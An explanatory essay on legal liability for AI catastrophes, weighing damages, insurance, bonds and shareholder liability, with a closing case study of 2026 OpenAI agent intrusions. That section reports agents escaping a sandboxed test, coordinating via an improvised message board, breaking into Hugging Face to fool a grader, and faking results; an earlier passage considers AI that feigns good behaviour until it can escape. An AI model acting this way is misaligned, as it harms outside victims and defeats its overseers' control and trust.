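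Weil wants strict liability because victims may struggle to prove that a reasonable precaution would have prevented their injury. If they lose for that reason, the court has no award to which it could add punitive damages.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for strict liability on narrower grounds, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other services. Courts already apply strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro argues that advanced AI is similarly dangerous to digital infrastructure because its makers admit that their safeguards are imperfect. Under strict liability, the company hosting a model and the person using it might both be liable for the full harm, and jurors would not have to read cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's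 model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier AI.

Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, while the break-ins mainly involved data. The proposal also doesn't address extinction, and a developer that paid only for stolen data would have little reason to worry about a pandemic.

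Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability. One reason is that under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, judges will find it harder to call the work uncommon. It is also unclear which abilities should count as dangerous. Attacking a power grid plainly is, but the same skills help engineers find and repair flaws in their own software.

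Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a system. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI model. To help victims who lack expert witnesses, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence whenever a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The deceived patients could probably win under this rule, although the developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

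Strict liability has another weakness when the harm exceeds what a company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion and two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer one, because a jury may then excuse it.

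This is a good objection to Porcaro's proposal but a weaker one to Weil's. Under Weil's scheme, the expected harm is $10 billion for the first release and $50 billion for the second, and a developer of that size might be able to pay either amount after a near miss. It would then have a reason to choose the safer release, so long as it expected a near miss.

Strict liability could also discourage useful features. If a model writes code that a few customers might misuse, a strictly liable developer may block the feature for everyone. Weil proposes to address this by subsidising the benefits of AI separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about that one feature, and that a government could hardly design a separate subsidy for every useful thing a model does.

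### Insurance that grows with the danger

Damages will not restrain managers who are sure that nothing will go wrong. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A regulator would set the amount based on its estimate of the worst harm the model could do. The developer could release the model only if it found insurance it could afford or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. To get insurance, a confident developer would have to convince an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates the risk.

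With insurance alone, the premium leaves out most of the cost of a catastrophe, because an insurer whose policy is capped at $10 billion loses no more in a $50 trillion disaster than in a $10 billion one. But if the policy also covers near-miss damages, and the insurer expects ten awards of $50 million, it has to charge the developer about $500 million for them, so the developer pays for the catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong.

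Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more, and refusing to cover the riskiest. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers' record is mixed. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have charged too little to win business.

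Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance is most likely to reduce harm when it covers catastrophes that injure outsiders. Customers often avoid a product that hurts them but have less reason to avoid one that endangers strangers. Trout would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a single specialised insurer they own jointly. Without competitors, that insurer would not have to cut prices to keep customers. The law would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer it owned by itself.

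A developer may struggle to find any insurer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insurance, including losses that happen by chance, an upper limit on the loss, and a price both sides can accept. The loss from an AI catastrophe has no obvious upper limit. If no insurer will offer a policy and the developer can't cover the risk itself, it may not release the model. For a company with nothing else to sell, that could be as final as losing its charter.

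The reply to Hanson proposes requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and offers guesses about what would happen. The most likely outcome, at 55%, is a leaky ban, in which start-ups build risky systems that fall outside the legal definition, much as Uber got around the rules for taxis. The hoped-for outcome, at 10%, is that premiums start above $10 billion and fall to $3 billion as laboratories become safer. Overall, the reply gives the requirement a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, but still concludes that it is worthwhile.

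### Sharing the bill, or paying the state

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company can't. Similarly, when an American insurance company fails, other insurers pay its customers' claims through a guaranty fund. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, so it would have a reason to make its own systems safer. It would also have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. Developers might need an exemption from competition law to cooperate.

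Pooling makes more money available, but not enough for the largest disasters, and developers would pay nothing after an extinction. If five developers could pay $1 trillion each, together they could pay forty times the $125 billion that Friedman says Hurricane Katrina cost, but less than a third of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

Friedman recognises that a company might take more risks if its rivals would pay for the damage, and would normally make it spend everything it had before they contributed. But a large enough bill could still bankrupt careful developers along with the reckless one. Friedman also suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, model size and revenue. Under such a formula, a large developer would get no credit for excellent safety work.

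Another way to cover the gap is to have developers pay the government in advance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory state programme that would charge a fee for each large training run, based on how dangerous the run is. In the earlier example, the developer would pay $500 million before training began, whether or not an accident followed.

To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates a risk and also predicts what the others will say. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a company's answers when it calculated that company's fee.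 Most of the experts would be independent, and the government would fine anyone who colluded. The fees would help pay for safety research.

Trout argues that developers would learn more clearly from a fee than from a jury's award which dangers they need to reduce. A fee would also work without any near misses. But there is little evidence that the survey method would work for this, and Trout calls for more tests. Trout also criticises American nuclear regulators for basing reactor fees on power output, which gives operators no reason to run a plant more carefully. A fee based mainly on computing power would have the same fault, unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards.

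According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers in the American nuclear programme cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The paper recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes, in which the government could demand security measures in return for its promise to pay.

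Weil opposes this because it would relieve developers of the largest losses, which he most wants them to worry about. He thinks the arrangement is more defensible for nuclear power, because engineers know how to make reactors safe and regulators can require it. Nobody yet knows how to do that for AI systems of unlimited capability.

### Can a jury put a price on the danger?

Small probabilities are easy to get wrong by a factor of ten. If a jury believes the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, each of the ten awards rises from $50 million to $500 million. Trout expects courts to make such estimates inconsistently, and warns that companies might decide that hiring good lawyers is a safer investment than improving their safeguards.

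Weil suggests that jurors could rely on experts who test AI models. For each route to catastrophe, the experts would estimate the chance that the system could take that route and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the risk from that route is 1 in 100,000. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum, because the experts may have missed some routes. The estimate has to reflect what the developer knew or should have known at the time, so jurors may not raise it just because an accident followed. Experts can still use the accident to decide which routes to examine.

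Weil also argues that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury will have seen how the system failed, while a regulator has to guess in advance. Juries can make mistakes, but if those mistakes go equally in both directions, a developer can still expect to pay about the right amount.

That last argument fails when an award exceeds what the company has. Suppose the right award is $600 million and the company has $1 billion. If half of juries award nothing and half award $1.2 billion, the average award is correct, but the company pays only $500 million on average. For the argument to hold, awards must also fall when a company makes its system safer. If jurors can't tell a safer system from a more dangerous one, Trout is right about the lawyers.

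Some of the obstacles are legal. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a careful developer would not have shown. In the clinical-trial example, they are also 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit ratios the Supreme Court usually allows. Weil replies that deterrence doesn't depend on malice, and that a statute would give companies the fair warning that due process requires. A statute would probably help, but no court has approved punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened.

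Lawmakers would also have to change the rules on wrongful death. Those rules mostly compensate relatives for their own losses, so taken literally they would award nothing for a quick and painless human extinction, because no relatives would be left. Weil doubts that a judge would reach that result, but he would rather have a statute settle the matter.

He doesn't expect judges to adopt his scheme on their own. They haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's simpler rule for punitive damages, and legislatures that change liability law usually make it harder to sue. He hopes politicians will one day be frightened enough to consider banning advanced AI, and that making developers pay for the risk will then look moderate.

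### Removing the warnings and keeping the danger

A company that fears near-miss damages may learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, it could keep its AI agents away from patients while continuing to train systems that deceive people. Weil also worries about this, and his weighting puts most of the damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger danger. The weighting helps only while some accidents still occur, because a court can't award damages without a plaintiff.

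Weil's damages could give companies another reason not to investigate their models' dangers, since a developer's own tests might be the best evidence of how much catastrophic risk it took. His formula reduces this incentive somewhat, because it counts what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. But if the developer hadn't run a test, jurors would have to work out what it would have shown.

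Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers could add damages against developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that do not hire independent investigators. Developers would then pay more for remaining ignorant of harm. Ramakrishnan still doubts that this would be enough, and wants the law to require investigation before anyone is hurt and give outsiders the power to check it.

### Catastrophes without a warning

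A capable AI system that wanted to escape human control might behave well until it was confident of succeeding, so there would be no small accident to sue over. Weil answers that some dangerous systems will act too early, or will pursue narrow goals regardless of whether they are caught. He adds that the scheme needs only the expectation of a near miss, because developers who think one is likely may take enough care to prevent it.

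The scheme weakens steadily as warnings become less likely. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a single near-miss case, the award for the $500 million danger would have to be $5 billion. If the chance is one in a hundred, the award would have to be $50 billion, which is five times what Weil says insurers will now cover and more than many companies could pay.

Weil concedes that liability may deter too little if developers don't expect smaller accidents before a catastrophe, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to think either is likely, but says both might call for other policies. A fee like Trout's is one candidate, since developers would owe it even if no accident occurred.

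He also accepts that American damages would not stop a developer from moving abroad. A treaty to enforce foreign judgments would help but might not be achievable. If the government took over the AI companies, it could refuse to let people sue it, and it would care less about money than a private company does. Private developers may also be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, so he would add some security rules and government help.

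Some harm is too indirect for a lawsuit to address. Weil imagines a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI releases something dangerous in its hurry to stay ahead. No court would make Meta pay for the result, so he thinks the publication of powerful models may need direct regulation. He also told AXRP that only a ban would deal with a system that killed everyone even though there had been good reason to believe it was safe.

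## Whether penalties a company cannot survive change its behaviour

Damages, multipliers and closure orders all rely on managers taking more care when their company has more to lose. Larger penalties stop having this effect once they exceed what the company owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the full award against it, and Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how such a company behaves.

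### A company can lose only what it owns

If a company with $2 billion in assets does work that has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in harm this year, the expected loss to society is $200 million. The company's own expected loss is only $20 million, or 1% of its assets, because it could not pay the other $18 billion.

Suppose a $50 million precaution would remove the risk completely. Society would gain $150 million from it, but the company will refuse, because it would be spending $50 million to save $20 million. Tripling the award to $60 billion, or dissolving the company as well, would not change its decision, because the original award would already take all $2 billion it has to lose.

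For society, the best level of care still minimizes x + p(x)h, where x is the spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. But if a strictly liable company's assets, y, are less than h, it minimizes x + p(x)y. A company whose assets equal a tenth of the harm therefore stops spending on care when another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

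Such a company also takes on work it should turn down. If the project earns $30 million a year, the company will go ahead because it expects to lose only $20 million, and society will be $170 million worse off.

A company may take a precaution even if it couldn't pay for all the harm. With slightly more than $5 billion in assets, this company would buy the $50 million precaution, though it could pay for only a quarter of the disaster.

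Negligence law sometimes works better than strict liability here, because a careful company owes nothing. Suppose another precaution costs $15 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only $10 million, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts treat that precaution as reasonable care, it saves the full $20 million, so the company buys it. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence relies on this effect. But neither rule gives the company a financial reason to spend $50 million to avoid losing $20 million.

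*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* describes a laboratory test of a related case, in which two firms jointly cause harm and can invest to reduce it. Firms that couldn't pay their share invested too little, as the theory predicts. The better rule for dividing the damages depended on how solvent the two firms were relative to each other. This kind of experiment can show whether people follow the incentives, but its participants risk small sums, not their companies or careers.

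### What ruin means for a trillion-dollar company

Anthropic's market value was $1.75 trillion in November 2026, far more than that of the company in the example, but some disasters would cost even more. The table values each life at $10 million and assumes, generously, that Anthropic could turn all of its market value into cash.

| Possible disaster | Share of the harm the company could pay | Most it would spend to remove a 1% risk | What removing the risk is worth to society |
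| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 deaths | All of it | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 million deaths | 17.5% | $17.5 billion | $100 billion |
| 820 million deaths | 0.02% | $17.5 billion | $82 trillion |

A company could buy a great deal of testing, monitoring and security with $17.5 billion. If a specific safeguard would address a 1% risk of disaster, the fear of ruin may be enough to make the company adopt it, even though the company could pay for only a small part of the damage.

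The fear of ruin is too weak a deterrent when safety would cost a company more than its expected loss from ruin. Suppose the only way to avoid a 1% chance of a million deaths is to abandon a product worth $50 billion. Abandoning it would leave society $50 billion better off overall, but the company would give up $50 billion to avoid an expected loss of $17.5 billion. Decisions about whether to build a system, or to wait a year, are often of this kind. The fear of ruin is also weak when managers think ruin is very unlikely. If they believe the risk is 1 in 100,000, they will spend at most $17.5 million to remove it.

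### Oil wells in Texas

Some of the best field evidence comes from small oil companies. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. An operator without much money could instead abandon it to the state as an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring operators to post bonds. A bond is typically a promise by an insurer or similar firm to pay if the operator doesn't, so the issuer has a reason to charge risky operators more.

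Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next. The rule applied to each company from its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies still waiting for their turn. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives these figures:

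| Outcome | Before the rule | As the rule took effect or afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth of companies: share leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of companies: share leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Orphan wells left each month by departing companies | About 16 | About 3 |

Output at the smaller companies fell by about 5%. Violations of rules protecting water fell by roughly a quarter, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana to account for any industry-wide changes, and still found a 51% fall in blowouts in Texas.

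The bond requirement made some companies more careful and drove others out. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), many small drillers cut production, while those with the worst environmental records quit. Most of their oil stayed in production under new owners. Among the smallest three-fifths of companies, the share of good leases that changed hands in a year rose from about 4% to 13%. The requirement therefore ended some companies before they could do more damage, without a court deciding how bad their conduct had been.

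The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on departures because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compared the whole state before and after the law.

Four-fifths of the companies had revenue below about $1 million a year. The largest fifth barely reacted to the rule, presumably because they could already afford to plug their wells. A frontier developer whose AI system kills a hundred people looks more like one of these larger companies. But in a $50 trillion catastrophe, a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay only 3.5% of the damage, the same share that a driller with $3,500 could pay of a $100,000 bill for plugging a well.

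The comparison is limited because every well eventually needs plugging at a fairly predictable cost, which an insurer can price much more easily than an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Even so, the money set aside for wells has fallen far short. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* puts the cost of cleaning up America's wells at $151.3 billion if governments have to do it.

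### Moving the danger to a company with less to lose

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and the plant's emissions sometimes stopped nearby traffic. The government fined the small company $3.8 million, but it never paid because it was worth $32. Alberini and Austin (1999) retell the case in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* as an example of how a rich company can pass dangerous work to a poor one.

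Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They reasoned that companies have the strongest incentive to move work into separate firms when it may cause disease decades later, because the damages are large and there is plenty of time to arrange to avoid paying them. According to the summary in Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, small firms formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries than the general trend would predict.

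That pattern fits liability avoidance but doesn't prove it. Ringleb and Wiggins don't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, and nobody observed the founders' motives. Alberini and Austin studied chemical spills in states that had adopted strict liability and found further signs that risky work moves to small firms. However, a later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, reports that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow. Small firms may instead have taken on riskier production.

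Alberini and Austin also found that strict liability made spills less serious, after accounting for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. So even when some companies escape liability, it can still reduce harm overall.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) has a stronger design. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to make a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. The decision mainly changed the law in regions where courts had held parents liable merely for being able to control the subsidiary, because other regions already had a narrow rule. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region, including plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies.

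Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic pollution onto land than the others. They made 15–17% fewer production process changes to prevent pollution, and their output didn't noticeably change. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, as Shavell's model predicts. It was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress or already owed money for environmental damage.

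The 5–9% increase is modest. The plants kept up most of their efforts to limit pollution after their parent companies gained protection, perhaps because of regulation, reputation or the subsidiary's own fear of bankruptcy. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* links each extra layer of corporate hierarchy to 39% more toxic emissions. That is only an association, and companies may put their dirtiest plants in the lowest layers to begin with.

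Companies can also sell a liability to an unrelated buyer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had been transferred to a new owner were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that went to small firms were the least likely to be plugged. Small firms sometimes have a good reason to buy an old well, because their lower costs let them keep it producing for longer, but that doesn't explain why they leave idle wells unplugged.

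An AI developer couldn't do quite what Allied Chemical did, because a company worth $32 can't train a frontier model. But the developer could train the model itself and license it to a small firm that sells the riskiest services. A parent could also keep its AI research in a subsidiary, as Alphabet does with Google DeepMind. If a court treated it as a separate company, a parent worth trillions might owe little for a disaster that bankrupted the subsidiary. A penalty for the developer therefore has to specify which companies in the group must pay.

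### Companies that faced closure

Arthur Andersen is the usual example of a company destroyed by prosecution. Prosecutors indicted the accounting firm in March 2002 over the shredding of documents about Enron, and clients began to leave before the trial. The sentence was a $500,000 fine and probation, which the firm could easily have survived. But federal rules barred a convicted firm from auditing public companies, and few clients wanted a disgraced auditor. The firm had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

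In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction, because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. The ruling could not bring back the clients and staff who had left three years earlier, whereas a court can order the refund of a wrongful fine.

Andersen's partners must have known how much an auditor depends on its licence and reputation, but their staff still shredded the documents. Deterrence clearly failed there, but we can't tell from one case how many other firms kept their documents because they feared the same fate.

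In 2013 the lawyer Gabriel Markoff published a study of publicly traded companies convicted in federal courts between 2001 and 2010. He found that none had failed because of its conviction. The study didn't include Arthur Andersen because it was a partnership.

Markoff's result undermines the idea that any conviction destroys a company, but prosecutors had chosen which companies to convict. When they thought a conviction would destroy a company, they could suspend the case in return for a fine and reforms. They did this in 2005 with KPMG, another of the largest accounting firms, which admitted helping rich clients evade tax and paid $456 million. The companies most likely to collapse were therefore less likely to appear in Markoff's count. His count also excludes private companies, which are often smaller, and a convicted company's survival doesn't show whether it behaved any better afterwards.

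Prosecutors who hesitated to risk closing one of the four remaining large accounting firms would probably hesitate longer over a developer worth $1.75 trillion, and its managers would expect them to. But even a small chance of closure can matter. After an accident that killed a hundred people, closure could cost Anthropic's shareholders 1,750 times as much as the damages, so a 1 in 1,750 chance that a court would close the company would double their expected loss. If a disaster cost more than the company is worth, full damages would already bankrupt it, so the threat of closure would not add to shareholders' expected loss.

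### Bonds and insurance

The Texas law worked by putting a third party's money at risk. The judgment-proof company in the first example won't arrange this voluntarily, because full insurance would cost it $200 million at a fair price, ten times what it expects to lose without insurance. Nine-tenths of that premium would cover harm that the victims would otherwise bear.

Suppose the law requires full insurance. If the insurer can check whether the company has taken the $50 million precaution, the company will take it, because doing so lowers its premium. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same whatever the company does. Shavell shows that the company may then take even less care than it would uninsured, because it no longer risks its own $2 billion.

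Requiring a minimum amount of assets has a different drawback, because it can exclude owners who could pay for the expected harm. An accident at a chemical plant might do millions of dollars of damage but be so unlikely that the expected harm is only $100,000. An owner who could pay the $100,000 might not have the $2 million in assets that the law required. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both kinds of requirement can keep out companies that ought to be in business.

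For the largest AI developers, insurance would add very little to the money available to victims. Weil says liability policies currently stop at $10 billion, which is about 0.6% of Anthropic's value. For a start-up worth $100 million that ran an equally dangerous model, the same policy would multiply the money available by about a hundred. The main benefit of insuring a large developer would have to come from the insurer's inspections, but an insurer can inspect an oil well far more easily than it can tell whether a model will deceive its users.

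A developer could instead set aside its own cash. This doesn't make the company wealthier, but it stops it from paying the money out to shareholders or losing it before victims can claim. A company that looks rich now may later fail. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that 31 oil companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year, leaving many abandoned wells.

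### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and abolish limited liability for accidents and other wrongs to outsiders. After a company had paid all it could, each shareholder would owe a percentage of the remaining damages equal to the percentage of the company they owned. Someone who owned 5% of a hotel company would owe $10 million if a fire left $200 million in damages unpaid. Under the partnership rule, the same investor could owe the whole $200 million if the other owners had no money.

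By 1991, asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven major companies in less than a decade. One of them, Johns-Manville, had put $1.7 billion into a fund for victims. The fund ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

Suppose Anthropic caused $10 trillion of harm and could pay out its full value of $1.75 trillion. If shareholders had to cover the remaining $8.25 trillion, they would owe about $4,700 for each $1,000 of shares. The prospect of that debt could change the company's behaviour long before any disaster. Today, investors who see a 1% chance of such a disaster have reason to value the company at $17.5 billion less. If they were also liable for the remaining damages, they would take off $100 billion, or almost 6%, a drop that managers paid partly in shares would notice.

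If shareholders were liable for the harm their company caused, they would try to sell their shares before they had to pay. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable the people who owned shares when victims filed their claims, or somewhat earlier. They admit that the evidence doesn't settle whether their rule would be better overall, but they think defenders of limited liability should have to justify it.

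Under this rule, shareholders also could not pay in full for a large enough disaster. After a $50 trillion disaster, each $1,000 of shares would carry a debt of more than $27,000, which many small investors could not pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to collect the debt.

### Making managers pay

The people who make a company's decisions may care more about their own prospects than about the company's. In Akey and Appel's study, the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives gained most when the share price became more volatile. Executives paid in this way can gain much more from a successful gamble than they lose from a failed one.

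Prison affects rich and poor managers alike, so Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, though he notes that these penalties are costly to use. Hansmann and Kraakman think making shareholders pay is better than expanding the liability of directors and officers.

Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* argues that personal penalties don't have to match the harm. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $82 billion, which no researcher could pay. But talented people have many other career options, and few would choose one likely to cost them $1 million. The proposal would fine anyone caught developing new frontier models and give the money to whoever caught them. The fine could apply again every day to stop rich backers from treating it as a business expense.

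This avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the fine is for doing the work and is due before any disaster. But it makes sense only if lawmakers have banned that work. As long as frontier development is legal, a similar fine could apply to something narrower, such as hiding a failed safety test. The law would also have to stop companies from reimbursing their staff. A $1 million fine would probably frighten a new graduate much more than a billionaire founder, for whom prison is the more serious threat.

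### The nuclear bargain

When Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s, the companies feared that one accident could ruin them. So Congress limited what they could owe in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Today each operator buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country has to contribute to a pool of nearly $16 billion, or roughly $166 million per reactor. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and the Act commits Congress to take whatever action is needed to compensate the public.

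The operator that caused the accident pays the same contribution per reactor as everyone else, so the pool gives it little extra reason to be careful. The pool does give operators a reason to care about each other's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute that inspects plants and shares lessons between them. Federal regulators also license reactors and can shut them down, so the country doesn't rely on the fear of bankruptcy to keep reactors safe.

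The same arrangement, with the same figures, would barely affect the largest AI developers, since the whole pool of nearly $16 billion is about 0.9% of Anthropic's value. Only a few frontier developers could share the cost, compared with more than ninety nuclear reactors. A government that capped AI developers' liability in this way would need inspectors who could recognise a dangerous model and had the power to stop it.

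## The 2026 OpenAI agent intrusions as a test of each position

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw that one of the company's AI agents had reached the internet without permission. The staff who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how much this mattered. Within a week, hundreds of agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the agents took little of value, but some experts think similar behaviour could end in catastrophe. The positions on penalties therefore differ widely on what OpenAI should pay or give up.

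### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to find and use flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gave the agents weaker safeguards than its public products because it wanted to learn what they could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat.

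The agents found one another through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Two research groups that study dangerous AI behaviour, METR and Redwood Research, later sent three investigators to OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

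The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool an automated grader, which they wrongly believed would reject answers obtained by cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

| July 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Agents set up the main message board |
| 9 | An agent takes over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
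| 11–12 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 | An alarm at OpenAI leads its staff to the agents, and they make the connection |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

The California Attorney General, however, says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

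Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, but it found no tampering with its public models and data, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. None of these sources gives a figure for the victims' losses.

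Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations without anyone noticing. Slabe reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" for its failure to seal the test environments, and that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

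### Repairs, inquiries and a lawsuit

Hugging Face did not sue. The two companies investigated the break-in together, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that helps defenders use its models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported.

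On 3 August the attorneys general of fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop this kind of testing. Alabama's attorney general then opened an investigation under consumer-protection law, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal opened inquiries. The European Commission held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission about an earlier case, in which agents had taken over a dormant German wiki to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

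OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and calling its practices a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging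 Face hack*, 2026).

California is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions. The court orders are likely to matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

### What OpenAI would owe

Suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million in staff time, specialists and repairs. That figure is invented, and Delangue's $100 million was a request rather than a measure of loss. People who want penalties to match the harm would have OpenAI pay the $5 million and stay in business.

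Hugging Face would have had a good negligence case. OpenAI already used software to check its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not need that evidence, but a court would first have to extend the doctrine to stolen data, as Porcaro concedes.

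Polinsky and Shavell's rule, which divides the harm by the chance of liability, would raise the award if such incidents usually stay hidden. OpenAI disclosed 27 of the 80 incidents. If victims could sue only over those 27, the chance of liability would be about one in three and the total award would be about $15 million. This is a rough guess, because many of the 80 may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

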